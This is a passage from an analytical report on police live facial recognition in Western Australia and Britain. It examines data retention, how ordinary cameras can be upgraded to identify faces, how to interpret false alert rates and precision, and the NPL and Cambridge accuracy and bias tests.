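| Data from an alert | Within 31 days, unless a case or complaint needs it | Biometric data after each deployment; alert details kept if an investigation or complaint needs them |
| Watchlist | Within 24 hours | Biometric data after each deployment |
| Camera footage | Within 31 days, with exceptions | No period given |

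Western Australia's rules appear stricter but are less complete. The WA Police Force states that it did not save images of people who were not on its list, but its *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) lists camera footage as a separate type of data and gives no retention period for it. Perhaps the cameras do not record, or record only pixelated faces, or the force has a retention period that it has not published. Its *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) permits retention "only where a match occurs". The trial produced nine incorrect alerts, and the force reviews such alerts after deployments, so it presumably kept some information about nine people it was not looking for.

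Outsiders can check the published rules for gaps like these and visit a deployment to see whether the signs are up, but they cannot verify that the system deletes face templates. The Western Australian system scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, so the public has to trust that it deleted the other 1.38 million or so templates. A person who asks for their data and receives nothing cannot tell whether the system deleted it or the force failed to find it.

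The force ranked keeping data too long and not deleting it adequately among its highest privacy risks, then judged that its controls reduced both to low. The published assessment refers to a register of those risks but does not include it. OIC WA had no part in designing the trial and is requesting information. The force is conducting its own evaluation.

British forces have had more outside scrutiny, though mostly of their procedures. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gave live facial recognition in South Wales a "high" assurance rating in its *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025). The auditors reviewed documents, interviewed staff, inspected selected records and watched demonstrations. They also told the force to record its retention periods accurately and consistently in all its core documents. The audit did not focus on examining the technology,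 according to Biometric Update's *ICO encouraged by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the ICO has since audited five forces and found inconsistent compliance and a need for clearer records.

A technical audit could test deletion. A volunteer who is not on the watchlist walks past the cameras several times while the auditor records the system's network traffic. The auditor then copies the machine's storage, including temporary files and backups, and searches it for the volunteer's face and template. The search should find any footage that the policy allows and nothing else. The test covers only one machine and one software version, so the auditor should repeat it without warning after an update.

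### How a counting camera becomes an identifying one

A software update and a watchlist can turn a camera that counts pedestrians into one that recognizes faces, because the camera already has a lens, a processor and usually a network connection. The update adds one model to detect faces and another to turn them into templates, which can then be compared with the watchlist. The operator can do this without anyone touching the camera, and people walking past have no way to notice the change.

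Cities are already adding identification to general camera networks. Hong Kong switched on facial recognition in November 2026 on a network that had been growing for years. In London, Westminster City Council plans to build live facial recognition into its new CCTV network, according to Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End*. The Metropolitan Police has said the cameras will be active only when officers are on the ground, but a later policy could drop that condition without changing the equipment. OIC WA warns that using existing CCTV cameras would greatly increase the privacy risks of Western Australia's system. The trial did not commit the police to using those cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*.

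Sometimes footage can be put to a new use without updating the camera, because another company can analyse the stored recordings. Flock, an American firm known for its plate-reading cameras, says it will not add facial recognition. But another firm, VIDIZMO, offered a Tennessee police official a platform to search Flock data by face, according to a 404 Media report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026). A system that already recognises faces can be given a new purpose just by adding a new watchlist, as in the British plans to search for visa overstayers.

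The most dependable technical limit is a camera that cannot capture a usable face. If a picture 1,920 pixels wide covers 20 metres of pavement, a face 15 centimetres across is about 14 pixels wide, which is enough to count a person but far too few to match a face reliably. If the same camera zooms in to cover 4 metres, the face is 72 pixels wide. A buyer who wants only counts should therefore choose a fixed wide lens and turn down a sharper camera offered for future needs.

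How well other limits work depends on who controls them. A camera can reject any software without a valid digital signature, but this prevents little if the operator and the vendor hold the only keys. Requiring another signature from an independent body would let that body block a new function. A network filter can limit the camera to sending one number every 15 minutes. The Metropolitan Police's facial recognition watchlists include the reason for seeking each person, so the software could reject any entry whose reason is not on the signed authorisation. It could also reject any list more than 24 hours old.

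The contract should name the permitted outputs and prohibit everything else, including face matching, plate reading and following people between cameras. It should forbid the vendor from activating new functions remotely, reusing footage for training or giving another company access, and it should allow independent inspections. If the operator and the vendor both want a new function, they can still amend the contract to allow it. A city can guard against this by requiring a public council vote before any such amendment takes effect.

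### A retention checklist

The periods below are a starting point for an operator to adapt to local law. Some follow the British police rules, and others are stricter.

| Data | When to delete it | Reason to keep it longer |
|---|---|---|
| Templates with no alert | At once, without writing them to disk | None |
| Templates and images from alerts | Within 24 hours | A named case or complaint |
| Watchlist and the USB stick that carried it | Within 24 hours of the deployment ending | None; make a new list next time |
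| Raw video from facial recognition | Within 31 days, with no face searches unless separately authorised | A named case or complaint, or approved testing |
| Raw video from counting | As soon as the software has counted | Approved accuracy tests with an end date |
| Clips of falls, fights or intrusions | When staff close the alert | An injury, investigation or complaint |
| Plate reads that match no list | At once | None |
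| Skeletons and movement tracks | Seconds after the person leaves the view | A link to an open alert |
| Counts | When planners no longer need them | None; combine very small counts first |
| Logs of users, versions and deletions | After the next independent audit | An unresolved finding |

Sethupathy and colleagues' system discards a person's joint data after that person has been missing for 60 frames, or two seconds at 30 frames a second, which shows that short retention periods are practical for skeletons. For every row, the operator should also list the copies, such as backups, pictures sent to officers' phones and files sent to a vendor to diagnose a fault, because wiping the computer in the van does not delete them.

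## Reading error rates

A live facial recognition system deletes nearly everything it processes, so outsiders have to judge it mostly from a few published totals: faces scanned, alerts, false alerts and arrests. Correct error rates calculated from the same totals can differ by a factor of several thousand.

### False alerts per scan and per alert

Western Australia's trial ran from 22 June to 31 October 2026, with 100 deployments at 43 places. The WA Police Force reports an error rate of 0.00065 per cent, which is nine incorrect alerts divided by all scans. Dividing the nine by all alerts gives 3.08 per cent. London's figures come from the Metropolitan Police's annual report. The force announced that report in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), which also uses the rate per scan.

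| | Western Australia, June to October 2026 | London, September 2024 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 1,380,882 | 3,147,436 |
| Alerts | 292 | 2,077 |
| False alerts | 9 | 10 |
| False alerts as a share of scans | 0.00065% (1 in 153,000) | 0.0003% (1 in 315,000) |
| False alerts as a share of alerts | 3.08% (1 in 32) | 0.48% (1 in 208) |
| Arrests | 122 | 962 |

A shopper who wants to know how likely the cameras are to flag her wrongly needs the rate of false alerts per scan. An officer who wants to know how likely an alert is to be wrong needs the share of alerts that are false. Somebody planning shifts may prefer the rate per deployment, which in Western Australia was about one false alert in every eleven deployments. None of these rates includes people on the watchlist who walked past without triggering an alert.

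The rate per scan is also an average over people with very different risks of a false alert. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, three volunteers set off all seven false alerts at a threshold of 55. Someone who resembles a person on the watchlist may set off alerts repeatedly, while most people never will.

A correct alert means only that the software matched the right person. In London, fewer than half the alerts led to an arrest. In Western Australia, 146 of the people officers identified were registered sex offenders, who may not have been breaking any rules. Precision therefore rises when a force adds to its watchlist people it only wants to check on, provided they walk past the cameras.

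Campaigners object that police publish the more flattering error rate. Big Brother Watch (2023) cites a deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020 that scanned 8,600 faces and raised eight alerts, seven of them false. False alerts made up 0.081 per cent of faces scanned but 87.5 per cent of alerts. The group adds that a force could scan 100,000 people, raise 17 false alerts and no correct ones, and still report a rate of 0.017 per cent.

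British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Its false alert rate, about 0.0003 per cent of scans, matches the Metropolitan Police's. But the only alert at the stations was false, compared with one in 208 of the Metropolitan Police's alerts on London's streets.

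Police in Western Australia regard their rate per scan as evidence of "a high level of system accuracy", and they add that officers check every alert and that an alert alone is not grounds for an arrest. The rate per scan supports the claim that the cameras rarely flag a passer-by wrongly, but it cannot show that officers should trust an alert. The British Transport Police figures are the clearest proof of this.

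The campaigners' older numbers are out of date. Between 2016 and May 2023, the Metropolitan Police's cameras raised 175 alerts, of which 150 were false. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2017 they raised 96 alerts, of which 95 were false. At the 2026 Carnival they raised 221, and the force confirmed one as false. South East Londoner reports that London's false alert rate fell from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025. The improvement is real, but the 2020 rate is based on just eight alerts at Oxford Circus, the only ones in Big Brother Watch's list for that year.

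Error counts can also be confusing when they cover different periods. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts "last year", meaning 2025, while the annual report gives 10 for the year to September 2025. The two periods overlap by nine months, so adding the figures could count some alerts twice.

Eight of London's ten false alerts in the annual report were for black people, according to the BBC. Big Brother Watch called this disturbing, and the force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Testing for significance requires the share of black people among those who walked past, which an ordinary deployment does not measure. If the share was 40 per cent and each false alert was independent, eight or more out of ten would occur by chance about once in 80 times. If it was half,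 the chance would be about one in 18. The result also depends on the make-up of the watchlist, so the ten cases alone cannot show whether the software treats groups equally. The small sample does not rule out a real difference.

### Working out precision

An operator can estimate precision before a deployment from the base rate, TPIR and FPIR. If *b* is the base rate, here the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, then

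precision = (*b* × TPIR) ÷ (*b* × TPIR + (1 − *b*) × FPIR)

The top of the fraction is correct alerts per passer-by, and the bottom is all alerts per passer-by.

Suppose 20,000 people walk past and ten of them are on the watchlist. From its test of Corsight's software, the National Physical Laboratory reports a TPIR of 89 per cent and expects an FPIR of 1 in 5,700 with 18,000 images on the list. At those rates, the system finds 8.9 of the ten on average, and the other 19,990 people set off about 3.5 false alerts. Precision is 8.9 ÷ 12.4, or 72 per cent.

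University of Cambridge researchers tested the same supplier's software and found a TPIR of 50.7 per cent. At that rate the system finds about five of the ten, the false alerts stay at 3.5, and precision is 59 per cent. The number of people found falls by 43 per cent but precision falls by only 13 percentage points, so a buyer who looks only at precision could overlook most of the loss. Data scientists often call the share of targets found "recall". The College of Policing's *Precision and recall* explains both measures using predictions of burglaries.

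The base rate usually has a larger effect than TPIR:

| People on the watchlist among 20,000 | Precision at TPIR 89% | Precision at TPIR 50.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 72% | 59% |
| 100 | 96% | 94% |

The software and its settings are the same in every row. A force can therefore improve its precision by moving the van to a street where more wanted people walk. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists two London deployments in February 2026 with almost equal crowds and watchlists. In Brixton about 41,200 faces produced 25 alerts, while at Oxford Circus 41,000 faces produced nine. One extra false alert would have made up 4 per cent of the alerts in Brixton and 10 per cent at Oxford Circus. At the Perth Royal Show, Western Australia's police got one alert for every 15,000 faces, compared with one for every 4,700 over the whole trial.

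The College of Policing suggests an FPIR of 1 in 1,000 or less in most situations. In the crowd of 20,000, a system at that limit would raise 20 false alerts and about nine correct ones, a precision of 31 per cent. Before Western Australia had its final results, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia said that a rate of 0.1 per cent means 100 false alarms when 100,000 people pass through a transport hub, according to IT Brief Australia. The arithmetic is right, and it shows how loose the British limit is. The trial did far better, with nine false alerts where a rate of 0.1 per cent would have produced about 1,380.

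### Why a longer watchlist produces more false alerts

Every image on the watchlist gives the software another chance of a false match. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is *q* and the list has *N* images, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ ≈ *N* × *q*

The approximation holds when the result is small and the comparisons are roughly independent. Doubling the list then doubles the false alerts from the same crowd.

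The National Physical Laboratory uses this rule to scale its results. It measured an FPIR of 0.17 per cent, or about 1 in 570, with a list of 180,000 images. The rate should fall to 1 in 5,700 with 18,000 images and to 1 in 57,000 with 1,800. In all three cases *q* is about one in 100 million. TPIR should hardly change, because a wanted person still has to match the same photograph.

*N* is the number of images, not people. The Laboratory's 180,000 images showed about 116,000 individuals, some of whom had several custody records. Extra photographs of a wanted person may help the software find that person, but they also give it more chances to match an innocent passer-by by mistake.

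London's watchlist grew from 16,843 entries on 6 January 2026 to 18,561 on 16 October. With the same software, threshold and kind of crowd, the force should expect about 10 per cent more false alerts per face scanned. The rate of 1 in 5,700 is unsuitable for predicting their number, even though London's list is the right length, because that rate is for Corsight's software at a threshold of 55 and London uses NEC's at 0.64. At 1 in 5,700, the roughly 4.65 million faces in London's 2026 table would have produced about 800 false alerts, but the force confirmed 17.

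In the formula, doubling either the number of passers-by or the number of watchlist images doubles the expected number of false alerts. The College of Policing's guidance says that crowd size greatly affects the number of false alerts and that watchlist size affects it "to a lesser extent". This fits London because the force's watchlist barely changes from day to day, while its crowds in 2026 ranged from about 1,700 faces to 59,000. The guidance would mislead a force deciding between a watchlist of 2,000 images and one of 20,000.

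Allowing for list size can also change a comparison between forces. Western Australia's false alert rate per scan was about twice London's, but its list covered only about 8,000 people, according to AAP's *AI-assisted face scanning tech nabbing wanted people*. London's list was roughly twice as long, so Western Australia's false alert rate per comparison was about four times London's. This ratio is rough because it is based on only nine and ten cases, and the two forces may use different thresholds.

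Each image an officer adds to a watchlist raises the expected number of false alerts. Adding 1,000 images to a list of 18,000 raises it by between 5 and 6 per cent. If none of those 1,000 people is likely to come near the cameras, the larger list is unlikely to produce any more correct alerts.

### Essex and its claim of no false alerts

Essex Police resumed live facial recognition in April 2026 after a pause. In the next 22 deployments, the system scanned 353,000 faces and raised 173 alerts, which led to 143 interventions and 57 arrests. Corsight, which supplies the system, announced that none of the alerts was false, as Biometric Update reported in *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

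At the Laboratory's rate for a watchlist of 18,000 images, the expected number of false alerts is 353,000 ÷ 5,700, or about 62. If the two figures described the same system, a result of zero would be practically impossible. But Essex's watchlists are much shorter than London's. Essex Police's published results include a deployment with 2,305 images. If that size was typical, the expected number would be about eight, and with 1,800 images it would be about six.

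List size therefore explains most of the gap, but if eight false alerts were expected, the chance of getting none would still be less than one in a thousand. The Laboratory's rate is uncertain because it is based on three people. The rate was 0.17%, with a standard error of 0.13 percentage points. If the true rate were one standard error lower, about two false alerts would be expected in Essex, and the chance of getting none would be about one in six.

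Essex had also updated the software and revised its policies before it resumed using facial recognition, according to Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police to resume deploying facial recognition following bias risks* (2026). An update can lower or raise the false alert rate, so the earlier test doesn't establish the rate for the updated software. A higher threshold would reduce false alerts. In the Laboratory's test, each increase of 3.5 points roughly halved the FPIR, and at a threshold of 60 the prediction for Essex would be about two false alerts instead of eight.

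Someone also has to decide whether an alert was false. The College of Policing calls an alert "confirmed", whether true or false, only after an officer has engaged with the person. Some alerts count as true from the pictures alone, without that confirmation. Essex's 173 alerts led to 143 interventions, so officers seem not to have spoken to the other 30 people. Across two of the deployments in its published results, the force counted all 19 alerts as positive, although it intervened in only 14 cases.

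Eight mistakes among those 30 would match the Laboratory's rate. There is no evidence of any, and officers may have failed to reach people whom the software had identified correctly. An auditor could resolve much of the doubt by having trained examiners compare the 30 pairs of pictures without knowing how the force classified them.

Even if all 173 alerts were correct, the true error rate could still be above zero, as with the fight detector that made no errors on 500 clips. The upper limit for Essex, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3 ÷ 353,000, or 1 in 118,000. That would be excellent for lists as long as those Essex used, but the same rate cannot be assumed for a list of 18,000.

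The number of scans can be uncertain too. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025) reports one incorrect alert in 383,356 match attempts across 38 deployments up to February 2025, nearly all of them from August 2024 onwards. Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* reports a study that counted about 1.3 million faces from August 2024 to February 2025, with one mistaken intervention. If both describe the same mistake, the error rate was either 1 in 383,000 or 1 in 1.3 million. One count may include repeated detections of the same person, so readers need to know what was counted before comparing Essex with anywhere else.

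### The Metropolitan Police's 2026 table

London's force publishes one row for each deployment. The row for Wood Green on 18 March 2026 is a good one to learn from, because it has an entry in most columns:

| Column | Wood Green | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | Crime hotspot | The policy's reason for the deployment |
| Watchlist size | 17,338 | Entries on that day's list |
| Minimum threshold | 0.64 | Lowest match score that raises an alert |
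| Total alerts | 22 | All alerts, right or wrong |
| True alerts confirmed | 19 | An officer established that it was the right person |
| True alerts unconfirmed | 1 | Staff judged the pictures to match, but nobody confirmed it |
| False alerts confirmed | 2 | An officer established that it was the wrong person |
| False alerts unconfirmed | 0 | Staff rejected the match on the pictures alone |
| False alert rate | 0.006% | False alerts ÷ faces seen |
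| Arrests, other outcomes, no action | 10, 1, 11 | What followed |
| Faces seen | 31,360 | An estimate |

"Confirmed" and "unconfirmed" are used here as the College of Policing defines them. The printed rate of 0.006 per cent is correct, and so is a rate of 9 per cent, because two of the 22 alerts were false. The second figure is not in the table, so readers have to calculate it.

From January to 16 October, the rows add up to about 4.65 million faces, 2,880 alerts and 1,500 arrests. Seventeen alerts, or 0.59 per cent, were confirmed false. Another 49 are listed as unconfirmed true alerts, which the force does not include in its false alert rate. If all 49 were wrong, the share of false alerts would be 2.3 per cent. The real figure is probably much nearer 0.59 per cent, but a careful reader would quote both figures. Big Brother Watch complained in 2023 that police had recorded some alerts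 as true without stopping the person, and outsiders can at least see from the separate column how often this happens.

The column for unconfirmed false alerts contains only zeros. Taken literally, this means that staff never dismissed an alert at the screen and that officers spoke to every person the system wrongly flagged. But in the year to September 2025, the force did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged. Practice may have changed, or the force may use "confirmed" more loosely than the College does. In London, according to The Star, officers determine whether an alert was incorrect, so the public count depends on how they fill in these columns.

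A rate of 0 per cent in a single row means little. At London's overall rate of about one confirmed false alert in 270,000 faces, a deployment that scans 15,000 people will usually have none. In a small crowd, a single false alert can make the rate look alarmingly high. In Cricklewood on 3 August, one false alert among 3,500 faces gave 0.028 per cent, the highest rate in the table. Adding up several months of rows gives a more stable figure.

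The table also contains mistakes. It lists three alerts and three arrests for King's Cross on 16 May, and seven alerts for Bromley on 29 September, but classifies none of these alerts as true or false. For Uxbridge on 1 October it gives a false alert rate of 0.00008 per cent, but one false alert among 12,308 faces is 0.008 per cent, a hundred times as much. The outcomes include unconfirmed alerts in some rows but not in others. These errors barely affect the totals, but anyone using a single row should recalculate its rate.

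Readers can also use the force's table to check figures published elsewhere. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) repeats the claim that 1.7 million scans in London led to 44 arrests in the first four months of 2026. The table lists 50 arrests in its first ten rows alone, from 6 to 16 January, and 444 by 17 April, when the running total of faces had reached 1,700,390. The figure of 44 is probably 444 with a digit missing. The error understates the arrest rate tenfold, as one for about every 38,600 faces instead of one for every 3,800.

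## Testing accuracy under street conditions

To measure the true positive identification rate (TPIR), testers need to know who passed the cameras, because ordinary deployments do not reveal whom the system missed. They can replay recordings of known people or send volunteers past working cameras. Results from ordinary deployments cost less to collect, but testers can learn less from them.

| Method | What it measures well | Main weakness |
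|---|---|---|
| Replaying recorded video of known people | TPIR and FPIR at any threshold and with any watchlist | Leaves out the operator's own cameras and streets |
| Sending volunteers past live cameras | TPIR of the whole system in that place on that day | Too few passes to measure rare false alerts |
| Counting operational results | Precision and false alerts | Missed people stay invisible |

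### What operational results leave out

The published table does not show how many wanted people Essex Police's system missed after the restart in April 2026. Assuming all 173 alerts were correct, a TPIR of 89 per cent, which the National Physical Laboratory found for Corsight's software, would mean that people on the watchlist made about 194 passes and the system missed 21. A TPIR of 51 per cent, which University of Cambridge researchers found, would mean about 340 passes and nearly 170 misses.

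In an extreme example, British Transport Police had spent more than £320,000 and scanned half a million faces by late September 2026 with only one alert, which was false, according to CNews' *Испытание ПО для распознавания лиц полицией провалилось* (2026). The alert count is not enough to tell whether the software missed wanted people or hardly any walked past, although the Russian headline calls the test a failure. If the TPIR was 50 per cent, the chance of missing all of five wanted people would be about 3 per cent, so probably fewer than five walked past. If it was 10 per cent, nearly 30 could have walked past undetected.

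A force can find some of the people its live system missed by replaying the footage at a lower threshold. Essex Police did this after a false alert in Southend in October 2024, keeping the same watchlist of 1,322 people but lowering the threshold from 55 to 40. According to Essex Police's *Equality impact assessment* (2026), the software then flagged the five people from the live deployment and four more who looked like people on the list, though staff could not be certain. If all four were genuine matches, the live system had missed about half of the wanted people it could have found, but some may have been lookalikes. At the National Physical Laboratory's error rate for a threshold of 40, that list and that day's crowd of 39,401 would produce about eight false alerts, or about one if everybody in the crowd were white. The replay also cannot find anyone who scored below 40 or whose face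 the camera never captured well enough to use.

Independent observers can count false alerts more accurately, but they cannot see misses either. In 2019, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex reported on six Metropolitan Police trials in Soho, Romford and Stratford. The software made 42 matches, of which eight were correct (Thompson, 2019, *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*). According to Big Brother Watch, officers stopped people after 22 of the matches, and 14 of those 22 were wrong. Precision was therefore 19 per cent across all matches, or 36 per cent across those that led to stops. The force had commissioned the study but attacked its findings. Precision in London has since risen far above both figures.

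### The National Physical Laboratory's replay

The Laboratory recorded its footage in July and August 2022, while testing the NEC software used in London (National Physical Laboratory (2023)). Its 401 volunteers were actors, extras and police cadets. They joined the crowd at five real deployments, where an estimated 132,000 members of the public also passed the cameras. Most volunteers walked through the zone ten times, and staff logged every walk by scanning a barcode on the volunteer's badge. Because this log was kept independently of the software, it includes walks that produced no alert, so misses can be counted.

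In the later test of Corsight's software, staff ran the recordings twice. To measure the true positive identification rate (TPIR), they used a watchlist containing the volunteers' photographs and about 180,000 custody images of other people. To measure the false positive identification rate (FPIR), they removed the volunteers' photographs, so any alert for a volunteer had to be false. They ran the software at a threshold of 35 and kept the scores, which let them calculate results for every higher threshold without another run. From these runs, the National Physical Laboratory obtained a TPIR of 89 per cent at a threshold of 55, and an FPIR of 1 in 5,700 for a watchlist of 18,000 images.

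A replay lets testers compare products on the same faces and repeat the test when a supplier changes the software. But the recordings fix the conditions, which here made recognition easier. All five days were bright and sunny. Each volunteer had posed that day for an indoor reference photograph with even lighting, whereas a wanted person's custody picture may be years old. Volunteers were asked to walk normally, without looking down at their phones or bunching into one large group, but they did not have to look at the camera, and some wore sunhats and sunglasses.

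### The Cambridge test in Chelmsford

Essex Police also commissioned a live test from the University of Cambridge, reported in Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026). In February 2025, 188 actors of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups walked past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford while the police were using the system on the public (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). The researchers recorded 2,251 observations, about 12 per actor.

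Bland and Verrey first measured, at different thresholds, how often the software found people they knew to be present and how often it wrongly flagged people. They then compared the results across age groups, sexes and ethnic groups. Finally, they examined whether occlusions (anything that hides part of a face) were associated with the differences they found.

The TPIR of 50.7 per cent was measured at the force's own threshold of 55, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The force had bought Corsight's software, and its equality assessment cites a much better result, from a 2022 test by the US Department of Homeland Security in which the company's algorithm identified 99.8 per cent of people.

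### Why one test found 89 per cent and the other 51

The threshold cannot explain the gap, because both figures are for a threshold of 55. Even at 63, the Laboratory's TPIR fell only to 83 per cent. The length of the watchlist cannot explain it either, because the Laboratory's list was about 90 times as long as a typical Essex one, which would slightly lower its TPIR. The gap, at nearly 39 percentage points, is also far too large to be due to chance. Even if each actor had matched either every time or never, the standard error of an average over 188 people would be below four percentage points.

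The volunteers' behaviour is a more plausible explanation. The Laboratory's briefing removed one common cause of misses, people looking down at their phones. Bland and Verrey designed their test to replicate a real deployment, and they studied hidden faces separately. Essex Police do not describe the actors' instructions in their summary, so it is impossible to quantify this effect.

Camera placement and light probably contributed too. The Laboratory's recordings came from two cameras covering the zone in summer sunshine. The actors in Chelmsford passed Essex's own vans in February, when the sun is low and people wear hoods and scarves. The force has since raised the minimum width at which the software will try to recognise a live face from 50 to 60 pixels. This gives the software a better picture, but anyone who turns away before their face reaches that size now goes unrecognised.

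Different counting rules can produce a gap between two systems that perform equally well. The Laboratory defines a recognition opportunity as a period when a person moves through the zone facing the camera, and it reports that it focused on faces the system processed. It also counted a walk as a success if either camera matched the volunteer. Under technical guidance from the American standards institute NIST (2024), every person who passes the system generates a recognition opportunity, whichever way they face. If testers in Chelmsford counted this way, passes without a usable face would have lowered their result. For this alone to explain the gap, about 43 of every 100 passes would have had to produce no usable face, assuming the software matched the rest as well as it did in the replay. That is a high share for a test whose actors knew where the cameras were.

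The software may also have changed between the tests. Essex Police say the Laboratory did its testing in May 2025, three months after the actors' walks. Corsight adjusted its algorithm after the Cambridge results, but it is unclear whether the Laboratory received the adjusted version. If the two versions calculate scores differently, a score of 55 in one test was not equivalent to 55 in the other.

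A combination of hidden faces, poorer light and different counting rules seems more likely than any single cause. The Cambridge figure is the better starting point for an Essex commander planning a deployment, because it comes from the force's own vans in one of its towns. The replay gives a better idea of what the software can do with a clear image. Neither test measured the system that returned to the streets in April 2026, after changes to its settings and algorithm.

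In November 2025 the Essex Data Ethics Committee, which advises the force, told the police not to ignore either result and suggested bringing the two teams together to work out why the results differed, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). A simple way to investigate would be to replay footage of known people from an Essex van at the Laboratory. If TPIR stayed near 50 per cent, the cause would lie in the images. If it rose towards 89 per cent, the live equipment or the counting would be the more likely cause.

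### Differences between days

At a threshold of 55, the Laboratory's TPIR varied more between deployments than between ethnic groups:

| Deployment in 2022 | TPIR |
|---|---|
| Oxford Street, 7 July | 84.2% |
| Oxford Street, 14 July | 91.0% |
| Oxford Street, 16 July | 85.4% |
| Piccadilly Circus, 28 July | 93.3% |
| Queen Street, Cardiff, 13 August | 91.2% |

Differences this large would arise by chance about one time in a thousand. The three results from Oxford Street span almost seven points within ten days, so one good result does not establish how well the system works at a site. Different volunteers came each day, and some faces are harder to match than others, which may explain part of the variation.

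### Differences between groups

Both studies found that the software recognised black men best. In the Laboratory's test, TPIR was 94 per cent for black men and 86 per cent for white men, with the other groups in between. The Laboratory judged this variation not statistically significant, while the Cambridge researchers judged theirs significant. *Police force stops using facial recognition tech* (Stevens, 2026) reports that black participants in the Cambridge study were 31 per cent more likely than white participants to be correctly identified, and men 14 per cent more likely than women. Given an average of 50.7 per cent, this implies a TPIR of roughly 60 per cent for black participants and 46 per cent for white participants. Essex Police put the gap slightly lower, at about 10 people in 100.

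A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. Significance depends on the size of the difference, the number of people tested and how much results vary from person to person. With both sexes combined, the Laboratory's gap between black and white volunteers was only 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 2.1. The gap in Chelmsford was three or four times as large, so a test with fewer participants could still detect it. Also, when the software finds nearly everybody in a test, the results for different groups can differ only slightly.

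The Laboratory tested all six combinations of sex and ethnicity at once and found that chance would produce as much variation as it observed 15 per cent of the time. Comparing only black men with white men gives a gap of 7.8 points with a standard error of about 2.5, which would be significant if those were the only two groups. But they were the highest and lowest of six groups, and picking them from 15 possible pairs after seeing the results exaggerates the evidence. More black volunteers also attended on 28 July, the day with the best results, which widened the gap for reasons unrelated to ethnicity. The Laboratory's test could not rule out chance, but the software may still have treated the groups differently.

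Repeated walks by the same volunteer can make evidence look stronger than it is. If the software recognises one man's face poorly, it will probably miss him on most of his ten walks, so those walks are not ten independent results. The Laboratory avoided this error by calculating one rate for each volunteer and comparing volunteers. Anyone reading a test with 2,251 observations of 188 people should check that the statistics account for the repeated observations of each person.

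A police power can be unfair even when every use of it is accurate. The Laboratory generally considers false alerts worse than misses for the people affected, but a higher TPIR can also harm the group that has it, even though everybody correctly identified is on the watchlist. If 100 black and 100 white wanted people walked past the vans in Chelmsford, officers would receive correct alerts for about 60 of the black people and 46 of the white people. Black suspects would face arrest more often for the same conduct, and the victims of white suspects would get less help. Bland told Wilding and Booth that a black offender had a greater chance of being identified and that this "warrants further investigation". Better images or software might raise everybody's rate, so the remedy need not be to find fewer black suspects.

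Operational data cannot settle whether the system recognises some ethnic groups more reliably than others. Essex Police checked the outcomes of earlier deployments and found no sign of disparity after alerts, interventions or arrests. Those records begin with the alert, so they leave out the white suspects the system failed to recognise. The force also does not routinely record the ethnicity of people on its watchlists (Essex Police's comparison of the two studies), which it would need in order to compare alerts with the people it was looking for.

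### False alerts by group

False alerts show a different pattern. At a threshold of 50, with 180,000 images, black women in the Laboratory's test had an FPIR of 2.67 per cent, while no white volunteer set off a false alert. The variation was statistically significant at thresholds of 50 and below. At 55, an Asian man, a black man and a black woman set off all seven false alerts. The rates for each group imply that the woman set off five of them, or one for every two walks she made. Without her, the overall FPIR would have been about 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 5,700.

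The Laboratory acknowledges that seven alerts are too few to show a difference between groups at a threshold of 55. The steady pattern at lower thresholds suggests that a difference remains at 55, but it would affect very few people if the watchlist were short. The size of the difference on a real street also depends on who is on the watchlist. The Laboratory's list had equal numbers of men and women, and software tends to confuse people of the same sex and ethnicity, so women would face fewer false alerts if a force's list consisted mostly of men.

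Four of the six false identifications Bland and Verrey observed were of black people, who made up 23.8 per cent of observations. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* quotes their view that the imbalance was "unlikely to be due to chance alone" but "suggestive rather than conclusive". If the six errors were independent, at least four would involve black people by chance about 3 per cent of the time, but one actor could have caused several of them, as happened in the Laboratory's test. Essex Police summarise the finding as no disparity in incorrect identification, which is more reassuring than Bland and Verrey's wording.

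### How Essex chose a threshold of 55

Essex Police first justified its facial recognition threshold in an early equality assessment, which set it "at 0.6 or above" because NEC's software had treated groups equally at that level, Computer Weekly reported. Essex used Corsight's software, whose scores are not comparable with NEC's. The force had also tested its system on its own officers in July 2024 and recorded no false alerts at a threshold of 45. It chose 55 for deployments to leave a larger margin.

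Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, the Laboratory's official summary, covers three thresholds. The Laboratory called a setting equitable if the groups did not differ significantly, or if the group with the most false alerts stayed within the national limit of 1 in 1,000.

| | Threshold 50 | Threshold 55 | Threshold 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
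| TPIR | 91.7% | 89.3% | 83.1% |
| FPIR for everyone, 18,000 images | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 5,700 | No false alerts seen |
| FPIR for black women, 18,000 images | 1 in 375 | 1 in 1,200 | No false alerts seen |
| Equitable with 18,000 images? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equitable with 1,800 images? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

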